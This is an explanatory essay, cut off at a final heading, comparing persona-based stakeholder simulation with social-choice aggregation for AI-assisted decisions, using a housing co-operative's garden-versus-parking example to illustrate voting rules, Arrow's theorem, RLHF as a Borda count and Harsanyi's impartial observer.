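# Simulating stakeholders' perspectives or aggregating their preferences: how an AI model should reason about a decision that affects many people

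## What is the difference between simulating stakeholders and pooling their preferences?

People ask AI models for advice on decisions where any choice leaves someone worse off. A model can simulate the stakeholders, meaning the people or groups whose interests the decision affects. To do this, it imagines the decision from each stakeholder's position and works out what they would think or want without asking them. Or the model can aggregate the stakeholders' preferences, which means taking those preferences as given and combining them into one decision by a rule such as majority vote. Social choice theory studies these rules.

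For the most part, simulation supplies the inputs to a decision and aggregation supplies the rule for combining them, so one can fail even when the other succeeds.

### A shared garden

Suppose a housing co-operative with 100 members asks an AI model what to do with its shared garden. Option A turns the garden into parking, option B keeps it, and option C splits the land between the two. Fifty-five members drive and 35 garden. The other ten use wheelchairs, and their only step-free route crosses the garden. The table gives each member's utility, a number from 0 to 10 for how good an outcome is for that member, based on their own preferences or welfare.

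| Stakeholders | Members | A: parking | B: keep the garden | C: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 55 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Gardeners | 35 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Wheelchair users | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

In the simplest sense, a preference is only a ranking, such as the drivers' ranking of A first, C second and B last. Utilities also measure how much a person prefers one option to another. If a driver rates A three points above C and a gardener rates C seven points above A, their rankings alone don't show the size of either gap. Treating the seven as larger than the three also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another. Social choice theory typically works from rankings, as Baum and Slavkovik (2025) note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, though some of its models allow utilities.

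An aggregating model applies an aggregation rule to the nine figures and the three group sizes. This requires no understanding of what a garden is. Anyone can repeat the calculation and object to the rule, which is an advantage. The choice of rule matters here because majority vote leads to parking, maximizing the sum of utilities leads to the split, and protecting the worst-off member leads to keeping the garden.

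### How a language model speaks as someone else

An AI model simulates stakeholders by generating text. A language model is a program that continues a given text. Developers first train it on vast amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next. *The persona selection model*, a short piece from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that accurate prediction requires the program to reproduce how many sorts of people talk, because the training text includes arguments, interviews and stories. On Anthropic's account, even the helpful assistant that users chat with is one of these simulated characters, which later training refines.

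A persona prompt uses this ability by combining a description of a person or group with an instruction to speak as that person. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts from 47 earlier papers and found three ways of assigning the role. Some researchers address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some use the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some write a mock interview in which the interviewee has already stated a gender or race and the model continues as the interviewee. The prompts also conveyed the group in three ways: by plain description, by labelled categories as on a survey form, or by a name such as "Ms. Hernandez". Lutz and colleagues combined these formats into nine prompt types and tested them on five open models. For the same group, interview formats and names produced fewer stereotypes, and the survey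 answers were closer to those of real respondents. Two advisers who both simulate "the gardeners" may therefore get different answers because they worded their prompts differently.

For the co-operative, the model would run a prompt for each party. The simulated driver might complain of circling the block at night, and the simulated gardener might describe years of work on the soil. If the prompt includes a site plan, the simulated wheelchair user can point out that rows of cars would block the only step-free route, which a committee made up mostly of drivers could easily miss. Without the plan, the simulated wheelchair user might welcome option A because it would bring accessible parking bays close to the door. That answer sounds sensible, but the opposite is true for these ten members.

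### Four steps in any such decision

Someone had to obtain the figures in the table, and someone had to decide that members get a row in it while neighbours and future tenants do not. A decision on behalf of many people involves four steps:

1. Settle who counts.
2. Find out what each party would say.
3. Combine the answers.
4. Settle who may act on the result.

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discusses the first three under the names standing, measurement and aggregation. Simulation is a way of finding out what each party would say, while aggregation is a way of combining the answers. A model can do both, first imagining the answers to fill in the table and then applying a rule to combine them.

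The real alternative to simulation is elicitation, which means finding out what people want by asking them or observing their choices. The co-operative could send a form to its 100 members. But the results of elicitation can depend on the method used. Seth Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from this person's driving will speed, while a car that asks how it ought to drive will save energy, and either result could be taken as the person's true view. Baum's paper also cites a review of 41 studies that measured how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from minus 6% to infinity, and much of the spread appears to come from how the researchers measured them.

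Elicitation also cannot reach everyone, because nobody can survey future generations or animals. For such cases Seth Baum describes "measurement by proxy", in which someone available describes the views that an absent party would hold. This is simulation, and perhaps the only method left. The co-operative may have to simulate the views of its future tenants, but it can ask its present wheelchair users directly.

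Neither simulating stakeholders nor eliciting their preferences determines whose views should count. If a self-driving car learns how to drive from its occupants, the people who live with its pollution have no say. Seth Baum argues that designers cannot leave this question to the AI, because any process for deciding who counts must start with some people whose views already count. Women, for instance, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue more broadly that choosing the participants, the method for learning their views and the rule for combining them are all moral choices. A designer who appeals to what people collectively want therefore still makes moral judgments, but ones that are harder to see.

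Even a correct table and a defensible rule would not entitle the model to have the car park built. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point to two difficulties for governments that use simulated people. The outputs are hard to validate, and an accurate model of human behaviour can be used for harm as well as good. A board with accurate simulations of the gardeners could use them to look for a compromise the gardeners would accept, or to test which wording would get them to agree to the car park. Leaving the final vote to the members only partly limits the model's influence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares the moral judgments of models and people, warns that a model without the final say can still influence outcomes by directing attention and standardising the reasons people give. The models it studied also tended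 to give a single decisive answer where people would hesitate.

### What goes missing when one method does the whole job

Even if simulating stakeholders and pooling their preferences belong to different steps of a decision, the difference between them matters because people regularly use one of them for the entire decision.

Imaginative reasoning often leads to a verdict with no stated rule. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) reports tests of several kinds of moral-reasoning prompt on 12 open models. Its "stakeholder analysis" prompt directs the model to consider how each action affects the individuals involved. The model then picks one of two judgments, such as support or oppose, and writes out its reasoning. To reach that judgment it weighs one person against another, but the method does not require it to say how. In the garden case, a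 model could describe all three parties fairly and then recommend the split as a balanced compromise. The members would not know whether it had added up benefits, counted heads or simply favoured the middle option, which is worth 2 out of 10 to the wheelchair users.

Developers sometimes choose this openness on purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would cause harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean ill, because the possible damage is small. The document gives no formula for weighing the number of harmful senders against the severity of the harm. Anthropic wants the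 model to use judgment in situations that its guidance did not foresee, where a fixed formula could do badly, but this leaves outsiders with no calculation to check.

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli and colleagues propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), a more structured scheme that still leaves part of the weighing open. A model picks a population suited to the question, queries simulated individuals from it, and merges their answers into a response that discloses whom it consulted. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of mandatory military service, where simulated citizens might raise the country's readiness for defence or what young people give up by serving. A live system has time to query only a few of them, perhaps ten out of 1,000, so it needs a rule for choosing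 them. Kraiczy and colleagues take one from social choice theory that entitles large like-minded groups to a proportionate share of the places. If the co-operative had ten places, the drivers would be entitled to five, the gardeners to three and the wheelchair users to one. The rule doesn't settle how much the wheelchair user's answer should count in the final response, and Kraiczy and colleagues leave the merging of answers to future work. This gap matters less for SAGE than for most schemes, because SAGE is meant to show users the range of views and let them judge for themselves. But the co-operative has to decide whether to lay asphalt, so it needs a way to weigh the answers.

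Pooling has the opposite defect, because it often drops the reasons behind a preference. The table records a 0 for wheelchair users under option A but leaves out the route. Knowing about the route suggests an option D, parking with a step-free path along one side, which might suit nearly everyone. No aggregation rule can select option D, because the table has no column for it. The reasons also differ in kind, since a driver's 10 may reflect convenience and a wheelchair user's 0 may reflect being shut out. Some members would say the two should never go on one scale.

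*Accounting for Context* (2026) formalizes this worry. It considers methods that aggregate people's moral preferences without regard to the context in which they formed them, and proves that a broad class of these methods violates the weak Pareto principle, a minimal requirement that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The paper likens the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. It suggests collecting "thicker" ethical information through structured dialogue and argument, which would restore some of what numerical data leave out.

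### Training has already pooled some preferences

The co-operative might hope to avoid all this by putting the question to a model with no persona and no table. The answer would still contain an aggregation, one that took place during training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) this often takes feedback from thousands of contracted data workers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a scoring function that gives each response a single number *r*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual assumption, under which the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer response *y* to response *y′*:

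P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses without changing its original behavior too much.

When raters agree, fitting a reward model to their comparisons is ordinary statistical estimation. When they disagree because they value different things, the method still gives each response a single score and treats the disagreement as noise around one right answer. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, the reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that, with three options, this voting rule gives an option 2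 points each time a voter ranks it first, 1 for second place and 0 for last. It rewards broad acceptability, so a bland response can beat one that many raters love and many others hate. Real training data are sparse, so the match with Borda is only approximate. Some developers also reduce the raters' choices to a majority label before fitting, which instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training objective of this kind defines a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

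If the co-operative's members were the raters, a driver who prefers A to C by three points and a gardener who prefers C to A by seven would each contribute one label of equal weight, and neither label would include a reason. In practice, the raters are contractors who have never seen the garden, and the co-operative's model has learned from their combined judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when the contractors are unrepresentative, a model trained on their pooled labels follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. A persona prompt runs on the same trained model, so the contractors' judgments may also influence what its simulated gardener says.

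## What does pooling preferences require, and where does it fail?

Even if every figure in the co-operative's table is correct, the table doesn't settle the members' decision, because three familiar aggregation rules lead to three different options.

| Rule | A: parking | B: keep the garden | C: split | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (first choices) | 55 | 45 | 0 | A |
| Sum of utilities | 585 | 575 | 685 | C |
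| Utility of the worst-off member | 0 | 3 | 2 | B |

Parking wins a majority vote because 55 of the 100 members put it first. The sum multiplies each group's score by its size and adds the results, so parking gets 55 × 10 + 35 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 585. The split beats it by 100 points, although it is nobody's first choice. The worst-off rule, or maximin, picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score is 0 under parking (wheelchair users), 2 under the split (wheelchair users) and 3 if the garden stays (drivers), so the garden stays.

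Someone could fairly object to each result. A gardener could say that majority vote counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. A wheelchair user could say that the sum gives up a step-free route for other people's convenience. The drivers could say that, compared with the split, the worst-off rule takes four points from each of them to raise the minimum from 2 to 3. Better data about preferences would not answer these objections, because they are about the rules themselves.

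Majority vote and the sum disagree here because the members' stakes differ. A member's stake is the difference in utility between the two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result that a vote between two options produces the largest total utility if each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. Between parking and the split, a driver's stake is 3, a gardener's is 7 and a wheelchair user's is 2, so the weighted vote is 165 for parking and 265 for the split. An ordinary majority vote is sure to maximize the total only when everyone has the same stake.

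### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can also fail to give any answer. Imagine a committee of three members with these rankings:

- Member 1: A, then B, then C
- Member 2: B, then C, then A
- Member 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the committee's three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever the committee picks, most members would prefer another option. If it votes on A against B first and then the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. This pattern of preferences is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

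Majority cycles cannot occur in the full co-operative because its options lie on a line from all parking to all garden, with the split in the middle, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that there are no majority cycles when everyone's preferences have this shape. A cycle might become possible with a new option such as parking with a step-free path, because members would then also be considering access.

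In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that he wanted a rule to meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
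- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options meets all of them except the one that forbids cycles.

The Borda count, which awards points by rank, never cycles but breaks independence. In the garden case it gives parking 110 points, the split 100 and the garden 90. If eleven gardeners move the split above the garden on their ballots, the split beats parking by 111 to 110, although nobody has changed how they rank the split against parking. Those gardeners would have a motive to do this dishonestly, since they much prefer the split to parking. Borda is said to have replied to complaints about dishonest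 voting that he meant his method for honest people.

Other rules have the same weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s covers rules that accept any rankings, always name one winner and can choose among at least three options. Under any such rule except a dictatorship, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### What it takes to compare people

Arrow's rules use only rankings. Collecting the strength of preferences too helps only if one person's strength can be compared with another's. Suppose nothing fixes how a driver's point compares with a gardener's. Doubling all the drivers' figures would then add no information about any driver, yet parking would replace the split as the option with the largest sum, by 1,135 to 1,070. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility persists in this situation. It disappears once the rule can use interpersonal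 comparisons, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising escape from the theorem.

The sum and the worst-off rule need different comparisons. The worst-off rule needs comparable levels. To apply it, we must know that a driver with no new parking (3) is better off than a wheelchair user under the split (2), but not by how much. Squaring every figure in the table preserves all such comparisons, so the worst-off rule still selects the garden, but the sum switches to parking.

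Comparing options by their sums requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, but people's absolute levels don't affect the ranking. Adding 5 to each of the wheelchair users' figures raises every option's total by 50, so the split still has the largest sum. But the change would make the worst-off rule choose the split too, because nobody would score below 7 under it.

Whether anyone can make these comparisons depends on what utility measures. If it measures feelings, comparisons are hard to justify because each person directly experiences only their own. If it measures how far people get what they want, a model could set everyone's best option to 10 and their worst to 0. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is fair, since someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off. In the garden case, this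 rescaling also changes the worst-off rule's choice to the split, because parking and the garden are each somebody's worst option and so score 0. Resources and abilities, such as whether a member can reach the street without steps, are easier to compare, but they aren't the member's preferences.

Rough comparisons between people may be enough. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even very weak assumptions can narrow the options to a fairly small set. In the garden case, the split has the largest sum as long as a driver's point is worth between half and 1.6 times anyone else's, so the co-operative would only need to be confident that the value falls within that range.

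### Which errors change the decision

Most of the figures a model works with will be wrong by some amount, particularly if it has simulated the stakeholders. An error matters only if it changes the choice, which depends on its size and where it occurs. The next table makes one change at a time to the garden figures and applies all three rules again. Majority vote here means a vote on each pair of options.

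| Change to the figures | Majority | Sum | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B |
| Drivers value C at 5, not 7 | A | A | B |
| Drivers value B at 1, not 3 | A | C | C |
| Six drivers value A at 7 and C at 10 | C | C | B |
| Wheelchair users value A at 8, not 0 | A | C | B |

If drivers value the split at 5, the split's total falls from 685 to 575 and parking wins with 585. If they value the garden at 1, the garden's lowest score drops below the 2 that wheelchair users get from the split, so the worst-off rule switches to the split. The majority vote result stays the same in both cases because neither error changes any driver's ranking. In general, the more information a rule uses, the more accurate that information must be. The sum requires every gap between scores to be about right, the worst-off rule requires the lowest scores to be right, and majority vote requires only the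 order to be right.

When the margin is small, misjudging a few people's preferences can still change the result of a majority vote. If six of the 55 drivers actually prefer the split, the split beats parking by 51 to 49. An adviser who simulated one typical driver would miss those six.

The drivers' two-point error overturns the sum because all 55 of them share it, which shifts the total by 110. If each driver's figure were off by two points in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel out. Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that errors are independent. It holds that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about a question of fact, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows. Fifty-five copies of one simulated driver don't meet that assumption, because they all repeat the same error.

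The last row of the table shows the mistake caused by the missing site plan, where the simulated wheelchair user welcomes parking for its accessible bays. The mistake turns the wheelchair users' last choice into their first, yet it doesn't change the winner under any of the three rules. Testing how errors affect the result is good practice, and it helps the co-operative decide which figures to check first. But it would not have led anyone to the blocked route, because that problem affects ten people out of 100 and changes no winner.

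### Ratings-based training as a voting rule

Developers who train a language model on people's ratings run into the same limits, since under ideal conditions the reward model ranks responses as the Borda count would. Halpern and colleagues, in their June 2026 survey, define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Once the developer has found the best-fitting scores *r*, every response *y* satisfies:

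Borda(*y*) = the average, over alternatives *y′*, of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))

The left side is how often the response wins, and the right side is the win rate predicted from its score. A higher score always raises the right side, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, and these near-copies can change the winner. In the garden case, parking leads the Borda count. If a fourth option keeps the garden but paints its gate an ugly colour, and every member ranks it just below B, the original garden option, then B wins with 190 points against 165 for parking, counting 3 points for a first place. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, though someone still has to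 define what counts as a close resemblance.

A reward model can even contradict a preference that all raters share. It scores responses through a limited set of shared features, so raising one response's score also changes the scores of others. Training optimizes the overall fit, so the model may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit many others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen in simple linear reward models and a later result that extends it to richer ones.

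The ratings also omit some of what influenced each rater's choice, such as whether the rater gardens or uses a wheelchair. Researchers call these missing influences hidden context. With one comparison from each rater, an indifferent population looks the same as one divided evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these populations apart.

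Researchers measure the loss from this missing information as distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility that any response could give, divided by the average utility of the response chosen, in the worst case that fits the data. A distortion of 2 means that people might get half of what was possible. If the co-operative chooses parking from the rankings alone, it gets 585 when 685 was available, which is a modest loss. But the same rankings would also fit drivers who hardly cared and scored parking 2, the split 1 and the garden 0. Parking would then total 145 and the garden 410, almost three times as much.

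The known limits of ratings-based training depend on η, which measures how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, raters pick the better response almost every time, whether it is slightly or far better, so their choices give little information about how strong their preferences are. If nothing keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the worst-case distortion of standard training grows at least in proportion to η and at most with its square. No method that collects one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

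A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It trains the model to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons with any rival model, rather than giving each response a single score. When majority preferences form a cycle, the trained model varies its answers, so it avoids choosing an arbitrary winner.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that developers have not yet applied the recent work on social choice to widely available models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that if training only encourages a property such as fairness or resistance to lying, a rule learned from data may lack that property without anyone noticing.

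Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that standard training largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. This lets a designer calculate how any model would affect each person's welfare and then openly choose a rule, such as maximizing total welfare while limiting harm to any person or group. Where the limit is set can change the decision. If the co-operative maximizes the total but lets nobody fall below 2, it splits the land, whereas with a minimum of 3 it keeps the garden.

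### Are preferences the right input?

Even with a sound rule and accurate data, pooling may fail because preferences may be the wrong thing to count. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the preferences they report are only information about what matters.

Some preferences rest on mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their beliefs cannot both be right, so it would be odd to cite their unanimous preference as a reason for the duel.

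Other preferences are adaptive, meaning people have adjusted them to poor circumstances. A wheelchair user who has spent years taking detours might score the split at 5, while someone who expected equal access would give it 2. If all ten scored it at 5, that would be the lowest score under the split, and the worst-off rule would choose it over the garden. The rule is meant to protect whoever has least, but it would protect these members less because they had learned to expect less.

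Preferences also leave out facts that many people consider decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving money from rich Peter to poor Paul, and then making the same transfer when Peter is poor and Paul is rich. In both cases Paul wants the money and Peter wants to keep it. A rule based only on who prefers what must therefore treat the two transfers alike, even though the first feeds a hungry man and the second takes money from one.

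Which question people answered also matters. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, their answers measure enjoyment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the same people might judge such a model wrong, all things considered, and that a designer could reasonably give copyright holders a veto.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale offer evidence of what a choice between two responses leaves out. They analysed 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Respondents disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many distinguished what it should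 do by default from what it should do on request, which they could not express by choosing one response over another.

The percentages are approximate. The respondents were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, and two people who sorted the answers into categories agreed only moderately. The finding that one word covers several different requests depends less on the exact counts.

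Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles and that the affected people have negotiated and agreed on. They add that much existing training already does something like this, because raters judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than simply saying what they would like. Such judgments are better input than raw preferences, but the group still needs a rule for settling disagreements. The co-operative's members could agree that access matters and still disagree about how many parking spaces it is worth, and then someone has to count votes, weigh claims or grant a veto.

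A stated rule also has advantages that a richer account of people's reasons does not have by itself. Because everyone can see the calculation, members can find the figure that determines the decision and ask for evidence about it. One person also has little power under a sum. A driver who falsely scores the split at 0 lowers its total by 7 points, and it would take fifteen such drivers to overcome the margin of 100. Under the worst-off rule, however, a single driver who falsely scores the garden at 0 switches the choice to the split, which every driver prefers.

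Some rules remove the incentive to lie altogether. Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss one that picks a person at random and does what that person wants. In the garden case, it would build the car park with probability 55% and keep the garden with probability 45%. It would never choose the split, and its expected total would be about 580, more than 100 points below the split's total.

All these safeguards assume that members report their own preferences. If a model simulates them instead, whoever writes the prompt for "a driver" determines 55 rows of preferences at once, which is enough to overturn the result under any of the three rules.

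## Does imagining oneself in everyone's place lead to the same answer as adding up?

Philosophers recommended simulating other people's viewpoints long before computers could do it. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who properly imagines being each affected person will end up adding utilities. If he was right, the co-operative doesn't need to choose an aggregation rule separately, because simulating its members fairly already commits it to the sum. But other philosophers started with similar imaginative exercises and concluded that we shouldn't add.

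### Changing places

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith asks people to judge their own conduct as an impartial spectator would, a well-informed onlooker with nothing at stake. He describes a man who would not sleep the night before losing his little finger, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had destroyed China. The spectator would see this man as only one person among many. Smith also asks people to imagine having another person's character as well as their circumstances. To share a father's grief for his son, for example, one should imagine being that father rather than losing a son oneself.

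Smith's spectator, however, doesn't add up gains and losses. Smith holds that nobody may injure another person to benefit themselves, even when the benefit is much greater than the injury, whereas adding up the two people's utilities would favour the injury.

In 1963 Kenneth Arrow discussed a similar change of places under the name extended sympathy. An observer ranks being person *i* in state *x* against being person *j* in state *y*, for instance being a driver if the garden stays against being a wheelchair user under the split. Such comparisons can be hard to judge. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) discusses an example from Amartya Sen. On a demanding reading, the observer has to judge whether it is worse to be a devout Muslim who eats pork or a devout Hindu who eats beef, holding each believer's convictions in turn.

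An observer who imagined being in everyone's place and ranked all nine positions in the garden table perfectly could apply the worst-off rule, which only compares levels. To add up, the observer would also need to know how large the gaps between positions are.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi used people's attitudes to gambles to infer the size of the gaps between their options. Suppose a driver is indifferent between the split for certain and a gamble with a 4/7 chance of parking and a 3/7 chance of keeping the garden. If parking is 10 and the garden is 3 on that driver's scale, the split must be 4/7 × 10 + 3/7 × 3 = 7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions has a utility scale of this kind and ranks gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities.

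Harsanyi's argument, which he published in 1953 and refined in 1955, has three steps:

1. The observer has an equal chance of being each member of the society.
2. Whoever the observer turns out to be, they will have that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. When the observer compares two outcomes for a gardener, the gardener's own preferences decide.
3. The observer ranks the options by expected utility.

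In the garden case, the observer has a 55% chance of being a driver, a 35% chance of being a gardener and a 10% chance of being a wheelchair user. The expected value of parking is 0.55 × 10 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 5.85, compared with 5.75 for keeping the garden and 6.85 for the split. These are the earlier sums divided by 100, so the ranking is the same, as it will be for any fixed group of people.

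The second step separates Harsanyi from the economist William Vickrey, who sketched a similar argument in 1945. Vickrey's observer doesn't know their future income but keeps their own tastes. Mongin objects that someone who judges every position by their own preferences is not impartial enough to make a moral judgment.

### Reaching the sum without imagining anyone

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains the aggregation theorem, which doesn't involve imagining oneself in anyone's place. Its three premises are that each individual's preferences among gambles satisfy expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that society follows the Pareto principle, preferring one gamble to another whenever everyone does. Together they imply that society ranks the options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference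 Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later writers repaired it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Their example uses fruit, but the same reasoning works for a driver who wants a parking bay and a gardener who wants a greenhouse. Under one plan, the co-operative tosses a coin and gives both members what they want on heads and neither on tails. Under another, the driver gets the bay on heads and the gardener gets the greenhouse on tails. Each member has a 50% chance either way, so each is indifferent between the plans, and by the Pareto principle society must be indifferent too. If *W* is society's utility, then:

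½ *W*(both) + ½ *W*(neither) = ½ *W*(bay only) + ½ *W*(greenhouse only)

Setting *W*(neither) to zero gives *W*(both) = *W*(bay only) + *W*(greenhouse only), so society's utility for getting both is the sum of its utilities for getting each one alone.

The co-operative could get all the inputs by asking each member about gambles, without imagining anyone's life. But the theorem leaves the weights open, and in the garden case a large enough change in the weight given to a driver's points would change the winner. To get equal weights on a common scale, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying that principle requires extended sympathy again, because someone has to judge when a driver and a wheelchair user are at the same level.

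An egalitarian, who thinks equality matters in itself, would deny that society should be indifferent between the two plans, even though the driver and the gardener both are. The driver and the gardener always end up equal under the first plan, but under the second, one of them always ends up with nothing.

### What do the utilities measure?

Sen objected that neither theorem has much to do with utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. John Weymark later made the objection precise. Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences among gambles, and other numbers could represent the same preferences without adding up in the same way. The theorems don't show that the numbers that do add up measure how well off anyone is.

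Suppose people are cautious about their own lives, so that their utility is the square root of their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of well-being each with one in which the first has 10 and the second has none. Total well-being is the same in both, so classical utilitarianism ranks them equally. The sum of utilities is about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one, so Harsanyi's rule favors the equal outcome and, unlike classical utilitarianism, gives priority to the worse off.

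His defenders have two main replies. The first is that a gamble is good for a person exactly when it raises their expected well-being, which would make utility and well-being the same up to a choice of units. This is hard to believe at first, since it implies that an even chance of doubling a person's well-being or destroying it is as good for them as keeping what they have. The second reply, from the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves, is that "twice as well off" may have no settled meaning until someone chooses a measure, just as a box "twice the size" of another could have twice the height or twice the volume. If so, people's attitudes to gambles may be the most natural measure available.

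Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also defend the aggregation theorem's relevance to utilitarianism by asking what happens when a utilitarian ranking of riskless options extends to gambles that meet the theorem's conditions. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think this settles the ethical question.

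Sen's point seems right, but the theorem still matters because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, it ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk. Someone who accepts its premises and impartiality cannot think that people should be neutral about gambling with their own well-being and also want to give extra weight to the worst off. If the figures from the co-operative's members are satisfaction scores from 0 to 10, neither theorem supports adding them unless they also match the members' choices among gambles.

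### Observers who disagree

Harsanyi's observer is supposed to be anyone, so all observers should reach the same ranking. Vickrey's observers can reach different rankings because people differ in how much risk they will take. A cautious observer might take the square root of each figure in the garden table before averaging. That gives 2.59 for the split, 2.30 for the garden and 2.09 for parking, which reverses the order of the garden and parking. Only an extremely cautious observer would rank the garden above the split.

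Harsanyi's version avoids this by having the observer adopt each member's attitude to risk along with their other tastes. But this only settles comparisons within one member's life, not whether it is better to be a driver with new parking or a gardener with the whole garden. Mongin shows that the theorem fails unless all observers answer such questions alike. Without that assumption, each observer adds up people's points using their own weights. An observer who counts a driver's point double will choose parking, and one who counts it equally will choose the split.

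Harsanyi replied that such disagreements come from ignorance. He argued that observers who knew the psychological laws that produce people's preferences could deduce how much satisfaction each person gets, and so would agree, but he admitted that nobody has this knowledge. Mongin argues that even complete knowledge would not guarantee agreement. He adapts a fable in which a banker envies a poor, light-hearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried. Both may understand the two lives perfectly and still prefer to swap. So Harsanyi's argument does lead from imagining oneself in everyone's place to adding up, but two careful observers can reach different totals.

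Another difficulty is whose attitude to risk should guide a public decision. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) points out that, under Harsanyi's condition, society has exactly the same attitude to risk as the individual when a gamble affects only that person's money. Many people think someone acting for others should be more cautious than they would be for themselves. For example, a board member who would happily risk their own savings on a new car park might reasonably refuse to risk the reserve fund.

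### Does a fair chance count?

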